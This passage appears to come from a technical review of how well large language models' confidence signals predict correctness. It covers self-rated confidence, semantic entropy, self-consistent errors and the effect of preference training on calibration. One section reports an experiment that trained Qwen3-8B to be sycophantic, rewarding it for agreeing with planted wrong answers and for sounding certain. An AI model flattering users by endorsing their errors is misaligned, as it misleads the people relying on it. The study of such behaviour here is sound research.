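The last column of the table shows Lee's correlations converted into points of confidence with this formula. The shares of right answers and the last column are approximate because the shares combine Lee's results for four versions of the prompt.

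| Model | Share right | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation | Extra confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.87 | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.119 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.143 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.68 | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.015 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.34 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.207 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.29 | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.273 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.22 | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.015 | +0.2 |

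Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when right. The correlations for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 were indistinguishable from zero. The largest gap, for GPT-4o, was less than five points on a 100-point scale.

Lee's p-values are below 0.05 for all three negative correlations, but they overstate the evidence. Each model rated the same three texts repeatedly, and one wrong match always causes at least one more. A negative correlation might therefore mean only that a model tends to be slightly more confident about a text it usually gets wrong.

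*Answer or Defer?* (2026) found an effect of this kind in models that answer yes-or-no questions about brain scans. The models' stated confidence depended far more on whether they answered yes or no than on whether they were right. In one of the two datasets, "yes" was always wrong, and in the other, "yes" answers were right more often than "no" answers. The correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the two datasets for all eight models.

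### When nearly all ratings are the same

The standard deviations in Lee's table are small, but a narrow range of ratings does not by itself limit their correlation with correctness. The respondent in Servajean and Servajean reports 100% confidence in right answers and 99% in wrong ones, which gives a correlation of 1. Repeated ratings do limit the correlation. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and it rates 97% of its answers at 95 and the rest at one lower value. At best, the low ratings all go to wrong answers and cover 6% of them. The other 94% of wrong answers tie with every right answer, so the AUROC is 0.06 + 0.94/2 = 0.53, and the correlation is only 0.18. If the low ratings all go to right answers instead, the AUROC is 0.47, so such a signal can be neither very informative nor strongly inverted.

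Cacioli's models were close to this. On average, 91.7% of their ratings were 95 or higher, and two of the seven models never gave a rating below 50. An AUROC of 0.28 requires the wrong answer to have the strictly higher rating in at least 44% of pairs, so Mason and Anand's models must have used more varied ratings than Cacioli's.

Some frontier models also give most of their answers similar confidence ratings. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more. Models from six labs gave 120 of their 167 wrong answers a confidence above 80. This is clear evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether the models rated their right answers even higher.

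### Standing by an answer

A model's confidence rating may reflect how committed the model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate call, each model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the rating predicted this choice and how well it predicted correctness. The AUROC for the choice was higher by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. Token probability predicted the two about equally well.

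The ratings predicted correctness only weakly, but they did not tend to be higher for wrong answers. Among the four models that answered without reasoning first, AUROCs for correctness were 0.533 to 0.645 for ratings in words and 0.502 to 0.675 for ratings in numbers. Token probability was a better predictor, with AUROCs of 0.623 to 0.800.

Values below 0.5 appeared only after Kumaran removed the part of the rating in words that token probability could predict. What remained still predicted whether a model would abstain, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness averaged 0.473. Kumaran treats this reversal as evidence that the rating contains a separate element of commitment. It could also result from the subtraction. Write $r_{vc}$ and $r_{tc}$ for the correlations of the rating and token probability with correctness, and $r_{vt}$ for their correlation with each other. The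 remainder's correlation with correctness has the same sign as

$$r_{vc} - r_{vt}\,r_{tc}$$

For example, if these correlations are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.33, the result is 0.10 − (0.40 × 0.33) ≈ −0.03. The remainder correlates negatively with correctness even though the rating correlates positively. This can happen if something unrelated to correctness, such as how familiar the topic is, affects both signals.

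Kumaran also examined the internal state of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before the prompt about abstaining. A simple classifier trained on this state predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66. Shifting the state in a direction associated with low ratings made the model abstain more often. The tendency to keep or withhold an answer therefore seems to exist before the model is asked to choose.

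This supports a link between confidence and commitment, but the two tasks are very similar. In both, the model sees a question with its earlier answer and judges whether the answer is good enough. Two such judgements may well agree with each other more than with the truth, whatever they are based on. We would see the same gap if both depended on how plausible the answer sounds.

### Answers presented as the model's own

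Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model rates an answer differently depending on who appears to have given it. Using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test, they presented each of the four options in turn, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and had the model rate it.

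Across six open-weight models, confidence was higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when it came from the user. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a scale in words. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Only one of the four options for each question can be right, so their confidences should add up to 100%. The totals averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the type of rating, when the options appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

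The models had not chosen most of these options, so the effect must come from how the conversation presents them. This is good evidence that signs of commitment to an answer in the text can raise a model's rating of it. Presenting an answer as the user's also improved calibration, so it is an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

But the bias does not explain an inversion. A model normally rates only its own answers, and adding the same amount to every rating leaves their order unchanged. If right answers are already rated near 100 and only wrong ones have room to rise, the increase can weaken the signal by narrowing the gap between them. To invert the signal, it would have to raise the ratings of wrong answers above those of right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration and average confidence, so their results cannot show whether that happens.

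### Plausibility, commitment or lack of knowledge

Self-evaluation may also fail because it doesn't reflect the individual model's abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve particular problems, yes or no. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which problems were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said yes and another said no, the more confident one did hardly any better once Moran and Whiting adjusted for overall accuracy. The models' answers seemed to reflect what is difficult for language models in general rather than for each model in particular.

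The model made most of these judgements before attempting the problem, so they may not fully apply to ratings of finished answers. A model with no relevant knowledge should produce an AUROC near 0.5, as in the impossibility argument, so lack of knowledge can explain an inversion only if the model relies on something misleading instead.

Models also appear to have information about whether their answers are correct that their stated confidence leaves out. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, which answers questions about images. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even when poor light reduced its accuracy to 0.22. Confidence taken from inside the model had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99, while stated confidence had AUROCs near 0.5 in most conditions and below 0.5 in one. Similarly, the activation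 oracle built on Qwen3.6-27B had informative token probabilities, but its stated confidence was inverted.

Commitment explains why confidence can be high regardless of correctness. But in every model and dataset combination Kumaran tested, models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, so a rating that followed commitment perfectly would still have had an AUROC above 0.5 on those questions. Commitment would produce an inversion only where models are more committed to their wrong answers than to their right ones.

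Plausibility is the best candidate explanation for why a model would be more confident about its wrong answers. The wrong answers in both Lee's and Mason and Anand's tests were unusually plausible. For example, the natural guess about a writer's age is wrong when a teenager writes formally, and an invented syndrome can sound more believable than a true fact about wombats. But plausible wrong answers do not seem to be enough, because the strong associations in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* only brought most error-detection methods close to chance. For confidence to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones, the test must also contain many right answers that sound less plausible than the wrong ones.

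## Repeated sampling and agreement on the same wrong answer

Unlike self-evaluation, which depends on how the model rates an answer, sampling-based confidence depends only on whether the model produces the same answer again. Sounding plausible therefore doesn't raise an answer's confidence score unless the model keeps repeating the answer.

### From repeated answers to a score

Agreement and semantic entropy are both computed from $k$ answers to the same question, after a second model groups the answers by meaning. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* that merging answers with different meanings makes the answering model look too certain, and splitting paraphrases makes it look too uncertain.

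Some versions of semantic entropy weight the groups by probability instead of counting answers. In the version that Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Semantic Energy*, a group $g$ has the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} p(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} p(y_j \mid x)}$$

A single group has a weight of 1, so unanimous answers still have a semantic entropy of zero.

The method assumes that a model's samples will agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong. This is often reasonable, because most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that is guessing will rarely make the same guess ten times. But the assumption fails if the model assigns high probability to one wrong answer. Here are four invented questions with ten samples each.

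| Question | Sampled answers | Most frequent answer | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris, ten times | right | 1.0 | 0 |
| Year a village library opened | the right year six times, four other years once each | right | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Number of steps in a lighthouse | one wrong number three times, two others twice each, three more once each | wrong | 0.3 | 1.70 |
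| Capital of Australia | Sydney, ten times | wrong | 1.0 | 0 |

On the first three questions, agreement and semantic entropy both have an AUROC of 1. Adding the question about Australia lowers both to 0.625, because "Sydney" ties with "Paris" and ranks above the correct year for the library. If "Sydney" were the only error, both would have an AUROC of 0.25. Drawing a hundred samples instead of ten would not help, because the model would answer "Sydney" a hundred times.

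Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, state the assumption formally. Let $P(a^*)$ be the probability that a sample gives the right answer, and let $\beta$ be the probability of the most common wrong one. The errors are diffuse at level $L$ if

$$\beta \le \frac{1 - P(a^*)}{L}$$

As the number of samples grows, agreement converges on the probability of the most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, its probability is $\beta$, which is at most $1/L$. Agreement above $1/L$ therefore guarantees that the most likely answer is right. If the wrong answers always split evenly three ways, $L$ is 3 and any agreement above one third is enough. If there is only one wrong answer, $L$ is 1 and no level of agreement can guarantee that the most likely answer is right.

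A user can't calculate $L$ for a new question without knowing the right answer. Khanbayov and Kurban estimated it for three models that answer questions about charts. In place of repeated samples, they used eight versions of each chart, drawn from the same data in different styles. When the most frequent answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, so a single mistake typically accounted for two thirds to three quarters of the wrong answers.

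### Errors that the model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's greedy answer to each question and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 responses had the same meaning. The other errors, where at least one response differed in meaning, can be called scattered.

Tan and colleagues used four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science exam questions). Llama-3.1-70B marked the answers against reference answers, and a manual check of 300 verdicts found one disagreement. For each model and dataset, they then built one test in which every error was self-consistent and another in which every error was scattered. The two tests had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers.

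| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy, scattered errors | Semantic entropy, self-consistent errors | Token probability, self-consistent errors | P(True), self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SciQ | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.633 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.923 | 0.522 | 0.624 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SciQ | 0.825 | 0.478 | 0.457 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.912 | 0.445 | 0.536 | 0.748 |
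| Qwen2.5-14B | SciQ | 0.876 | 0.543 | 0.548 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TriviaQA | 0.907 | 0.443 | 0.493 | 0.705 |
| Mistral-12B | SciQ | 0.821 | 0.363 | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Mistral-12B | TriviaQA | 0.909 | 0.449 | 0.628 | 0.750 |

Semantic entropy separated scattered errors from right answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but on self-consistent errors it scored only 0.36 to 0.54, with six of the eight figures below 0.5. Token probability and P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors than on scattered ones, where they had scored 0.65 to 0.86 and 0.67 to 0.85 respectively. Token probability fell below 0.5 in two of the eight cases, while P(True) stayed above 0.5 in all of them. Despite its weaknesses, self-evaluation still provided some information about errors that repeated sampling could not reveal.

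Tan and colleagues also counted scattered and self-consistent errors in nine models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. Large and small models may still make these errors on different questions. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors, but repeat one wrong answer on questions where the smaller model's errors were scattered.

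Besides size, training that reduces variety among samples might increase this share, and so could reasoning before the answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that such reasoning makes independently drawn wrong answers coincide more often.

Tan and colleagues don't settle what causes these errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. If most of the errors were popular misconceptions, different models should share them. But when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The Llama model is five times larger and probably knows more of the answers, so the comparison is a little unfair. The result still suggests that many of these errors are specific to one model, which is why a second model can help detect them.

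### Why the selection produces an inversion

The AUROC of 0.46 falls below 0.5 mostly because of how Tan and colleagues chose the errors, so it is weak evidence that the model is more consistent when it is wrong.

Suppose every error in a test has a semantic entropy of zero, which is the highest confidence the signal can express. A right answer can tie with such an error but can never beat it. Let $q$ be the share of right answers that also have zero entropy. Each of those ties with every error and scores ½, and each of the others loses to every error and scores 0. So

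$$\text{AUROC} = q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - q) \cdot 0 = \frac{q}{2}$$

The result can't exceed 0.5 for any model, however good. An AUROC of 0.46 corresponds to $q = 0.92$, meaning that the model was unanimous on 92% of the questions it answered correctly. The lowest figure in the table, 0.363 for Mistral-12B on SciQ, corresponds to 73%. It need not mean that Mistral's errors were any more stubborn than those of the other models, because $q$ depends only on the right answers. (The invented example works the same way. With "Sydney" as the only error, one of the two right answers is unanimous, so $q$ is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.25.)

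Two figures in the table, 0.522 and 0.543, exceed the limit. This is possible because Tan and colleagues selected errors using 15 samples and the greedy answer, but computed semantic entropy from 10 samples. A model that gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time could easily pass the selection and then vary once during scoring. If a single group always scores zero, an AUROC of 0.543 requires at least 8.5% of the selected errors to have shown some variety during scoring.

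In one comparison, Ma and colleagues kept only the questions on which all of a model's samples agreed, whether the answer was right or wrong. Every answer then had the same semantic entropy, so the AUROC was exactly 0.500 for both models on both datasets. Applying the same selection rule to right and wrong answers removed the inversion and left the signal uninformative.

Unanimous answers were also often wrong. Qwen3-8B's were correct 75.1% of the time on TriviaQA, but only 55.8% of the time on a Chinese set of short factual questions. Ma and colleagues could partly distinguish the correct unanimous answers from the wrong ones with a signal computed from the model's raw token scores, before their conversion to probabilities. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.67.

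The effect on a whole test depends on how many of its errors are self-consistent. AUROC is an average over errors, so if both kinds face the same right answers and $s$ is the self-consistent share,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = s \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{self-consistent}} + (1 - s) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{scattered}}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, an even split would give about 0.67, and the overall figure would fall below 0.5 only if more than 91% of the errors were self-consistent. In the other five cases where semantic entropy was inverted on the subset, this threshold ranges from 70% to 94%. An inversion over a whole test is possible, but only if a large majority of the model's errors are self-consistent.

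### Agreement over whole benchmarks

The largest direct test is Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, which analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew the samples, 50 at a time for each question. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999.

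For each of twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, Ding measured the Spearman rank correlation between agreement and whether the most frequent answer was right. The correlation was positive in all twelve, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. When answers are scored as right or wrong, a positive Spearman correlation means an AUROC above 0.5, so agreement was not inverted in any combination.

High agreement was still a poor reason to trust an answer. The table gives the results for GPQA-Diamond. The last column can be calculated approximately from the others.

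| Model | Most frequent answer right | Questions with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong at 0.8 or more | Wrong below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement of the three models but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Answers with less agreement were wrong even more often, so agreement was positively correlated with correctness but distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, which rules out bad luck in one batch of samples as the main cause.

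The figures have some weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions and again found that GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed more than GPT-4.1-mini's at the same accuracy. Some of the agreement is also on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer kept the same content for only 56% of the questions. A few of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, in which case a unanimous right answer was counted as a confident error. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same six of 46 questions, and on one of these every model chose D where the key gives B.

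A more recent comparison of Claude models used only 48 questions, with 10 samples per question. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.29 for Haiku 4.5, 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Opus 4.7. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, Opus was wrong 36% of the time. On questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model missed, the two chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. These rates are not directly comparable to the 9.6% overlap in Tan and colleagues, which includes questions the second model answered correctly.

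Ding also simulated a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive one if its samples disagree. The cascade reached an accuracy of at most 0.36, slightly better than the 0.34 from choosing at random which questions to pass on. Using GPT-4.1-mini for everything would have given 0.40, and using GPT-4.1 for everything 0.33. (Ding labels these figures as GPQA-Diamond, but they are closer to the averages over both benchmarks.) The cascade failed mainly because it sent the hard questions to a model that was no better at them. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples had settled on an answer used 60% fewer samples on average and left the error rate unchanged.

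Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data and found AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement. To examine why samples agree on wrong answers, they used other batches of samples to estimate how a model's wrong answers to each question were split, then simulated independent draws with that split. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong batches on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. So a stable preference for one wrong option is usually enough to make samples agree on it, even if they don't influence one another, although the analysis cannot show where that preference comes from.

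*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) comes closest to showing an inversion over a whole benchmark. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Llama-3-8B's most frequent answer was right 28.6% of the time when agreement was at least 0.75, and 30.4% of the time when it was below 0.5. Accuracy was therefore slightly lower when agreement was high, but the high-agreement group has only 35 questions. Treating answers within the same band of agreement as tied gives an AUROC of 0.50 for Llama and 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B. It is unsurprising that agreement was uninformative for Llama, because only 27.3% of its single samples were correct, which is barely better than guessing.

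Majority voting, like using agreement as a sign of confidence, assumes that the most common answer is probably right. Bahuguna found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 64 samples is almost never right. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because the gains on a minority of questions were large.

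Newer models make fewer errors, but many of those errors are stable. Bahuguna cites a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. In 60% of their errors, at least 80% of the answers agreed across rewordings of the question. Rewording differs from resampling, but if resampling produced a similar share of stable errors, that share would be below the 70% to 94% needed for an overall inversion in Tan and colleagues' tests.

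Agreement between samples should be a less reliable sign of correctness on TruthfulQA than on most tests, because its questions tend to elicit widely repeated falsehoods. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 there for Qwen2-7B, and 0.55 to 0.60 across the four models that *The Confidence Manifold* compares. These values are slightly above the chance level of 0.5, so the signal is weak but not inverted. Inversion has been documented only on tests whose errors were selected for being unanimous.

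### Do these methods only measure clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem extends beyond a difficult subset because most methods for measuring uncertainty in language models are forms of unsupervised clustering, which sorts items by similarity without knowing the right labels. Semantic entropy explicitly clusters answers, while other methods link similar answers in a graph and estimate how many separate groups it contains. In both cases the result depends on how similar the outputs are, and three answers of "Sydney" are as similar to one another as three answers of "Canberra".

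This is a fair description of sampling methods. Chen and colleagues extend it to P(True) because answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters in a model's internal states. That step is less convincing, since any signal that a model computes internally might leave such a pattern, including a good judgement of truth. Their data also suggest that P(True) and semantic entropy measure rather different things. Of the questions that either method ranked among the 10% most uncertain, only 8% were on both lists, compared with about 5% expected by chance. P(True) also stayed above 0.5 on self-consistent errors in all of Tan and colleagues' tests.

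Some critics reply that a measure of uncertainty should reflect what the model believes. If the model firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, high confidence is an accurate measurement, and the error is in the belief. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction but answer that it doesn't help someone who wants to catch errors. They add that researchers already judge these methods by AUROC against correctness, which shows that researchers expect the signal to track truth. This answer seems right for a confidence signal, which is meant to track correctness.

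Agreement among samples helps predict correctness on most tasks, even if it measures something else. In tests by Ma and colleagues, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77 over all questions. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports correlations of about −0.6 to −0.74 between semantic entropy and correctness for generated programs, after grouping the programs by how they behave. The assumption that errors are scattered holds well there, perhaps because programs can fail in many different ways.

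Chen and colleagues respond that easy cases dominate such averages. The formula for mixed errors partly supports this, since a test with few self-consistent errors can have a high AUROC even if the signal misses all of them. This is a reason not to rely on the average, but it doesn't make agreement useless for detecting the other errors. Chen and colleagues propose measuring how many errors a signal detects while falsely flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Under that limit, semantic entropy would detect no errors with zero entropy, because any threshold that flagged one would also flag every right answer on which all the samples agreed.

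## What preference training does to confidence

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats in every sample, and the training of most chat models can make such repetition more likely. A model first learns to predict text, then usually continues this training on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Both stages pull the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Preference training, which comes next, doesn't aim to match those frequencies and instead raises the probability of responses that people or an automatic grader favour.

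### Rewards and preferred answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones people will prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. A penalty keeps it close to the version it started from, called the reference model. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a reward $r$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

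$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs to move away from the reference. As Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, the optimum is proportional to the reference probability times an exponential of the reward:

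$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ turns the objective into $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is multiplied by $e$, about 2.7.

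Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, it minimises the average of

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It does not require answers to which the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to be right 80% of the time.

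Either method can turn a mild preference into near-certainty. Suppose that two responses start out equally probable and 60% of people prefer the first. A model that fits this preference exactly with $\beta = 0.1$ makes the first response $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as probable as the second, giving it 98% of their combined probability. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou et al., 2025) calls this preference collapse and argues that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

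### Sharpening

Now suppose that the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, $r = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/\beta}$, and the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them moves probability onto the answers that were already the most likely. This is sharpening, and $\beta = 1/3$ gives the fourth power. Real reward models score things like helpfulness and tone, but a real reward may still have a part that rises with log-probability. If $r = c \ln \pi_{\text{ref}} + s$, where $s$ is everything else the reward favours, then

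$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + c/\beta}\; e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

When $c$ is positive, the first factor sharpens. It can't change the order of the answers to a single question, because all of them go to the same power and share the same $Z(x)$. Each question has its own $Z(x)$, however, so the order across questions can change. With exponent $a$, a top answer of probability $p_1$ ends up at

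$$\frac{p_1^a}{\sum_j p_j^a} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j>1} (p_j/p_1)^a}$$

Here are two invented questions at the fourth power.

| Question | Top answer before | Its rivals before | Top answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | one at 0.45 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.50 | five at 0.10 each | 0.99 |

Before sharpening, the model is more confident in its top answer to A than in its top answer to B, and afterwards it is much less confident in A's. If A's top answer is right and B's is wrong, sharpening has created an inversion, and the AUROC on these two questions drops from 1 to 0. In the reverse case, it has removed an inversion. Raising the probabilities to a high power makes unlikely answers negligible, so the top answer's new probability depends mostly on how far it was ahead of the second most likely answer.

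In the earlier example of the Sun and the footbridge, the model gave "yellow" a probability of 0.75 and "white" 0.20. It gave the right year for the bridge 0.40 and each of ten other years 0.06. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing brings both top answers to about 0.995. At the sixth power, the right year reaches 0.9999 and "yellow" 0.9996, so on this account the inversion disappears. But a monitor that rounded confidence to two decimal places would record both as 1.00.

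If a question has only two possible answers, sharpening by a power $a$ turns a probability $p$ into $p^a / (p^a + (1-p)^a)$, which always rises with $p$. Using the same power on every such question therefore preserves their ranking by probability. Normalised P(True) is a two-way choice, so this sharpening doesn't change its AUROC.

Sharpening harms sampling-based confidence more. Before sharpening, the chance that ten samples all say "yellow" is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. Sharpening to the fourth power raises that chance to about 95%, which is also the chance that all ten samples give the right year for the bridge. The wrong answer is now as repeatable as the right one, so the two will usually tie on self-consistency.

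Sharpening can still improve a model's answers. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question and kept the one with the highest log-probability, which was often more accurate than greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher probability to its correct solutions than to its wrong ones. The method works when likelier answers are more often correct, but on the question about the Sun it would make the model repeat its mistake.

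### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Unlike sharpening, the other factor in the formula, $e^{s/\beta}$, can change the order of answers within one question. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong answer, which the user has hinted at, 0.40. The grader favors agreement with the user and gives the wrong answer 0.2 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong answer's odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.83. If the model answers another question correctly at 0.60, with no hint from the user, it is now more confident in its wrong answer to the first question than in its right answer to the second.

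*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, meaning to agree with users even when they are wrong, and measured the effect on its confidence. The training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. A response earned +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Another copy of the model had ordinary supervised training on 3,000 correct trivia answers instead.

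Sahoo then gave all the models 1,000 MMLU questions and used the normalised probability of the chosen option as confidence. The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after supervised training and 0.103 after sycophancy training. The original and sycophantic models did not differ significantly (p = 0.38), so the "collapse" in the title describes what Sahoo expects from stronger training more than what this experiment found. After a correction fitted on 200 labelled questions, the ECE fell to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.060 for the original.

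The effect might have been small partly because the model already tended to resist planted answers. In a check before training, it corrected the planted answer in two of three prompts, and 750 training steps may not have been enough to overcome that. (Sahoo calls the starting model a base model but says instruction tuning made it resistant, so it had probably been through some alignment already.) The test also used ordinary exam questions, with no user pushing a wrong answer. An inversion would be most likely on a mixture of questions with and without misleading hints, and ECE could not reveal one even there. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a sycophantic reward inverts confidence.

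Rewarding a model for sounding certain makes it overconfident, but this inverts the relationship between confidence and correctness only if confidence rises more for wrong answers than for right ones. That could happen where graders can't recognise the errors and are persuaded by a firm tone.

### Calibration before and after

The usual evidence against preference training concerns calibration. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities from an RLHF version of their models seemed badly calibrated. Recomputing the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

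Their fix fits the sharpening formula well. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a temperature of 2.5 undoes sharpening by a power of 2.5. Because one temperature worked on all three evaluations, this training seems to have behaved much like sharpening, at least for choices between listed options. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause problems that no temperature could fix.

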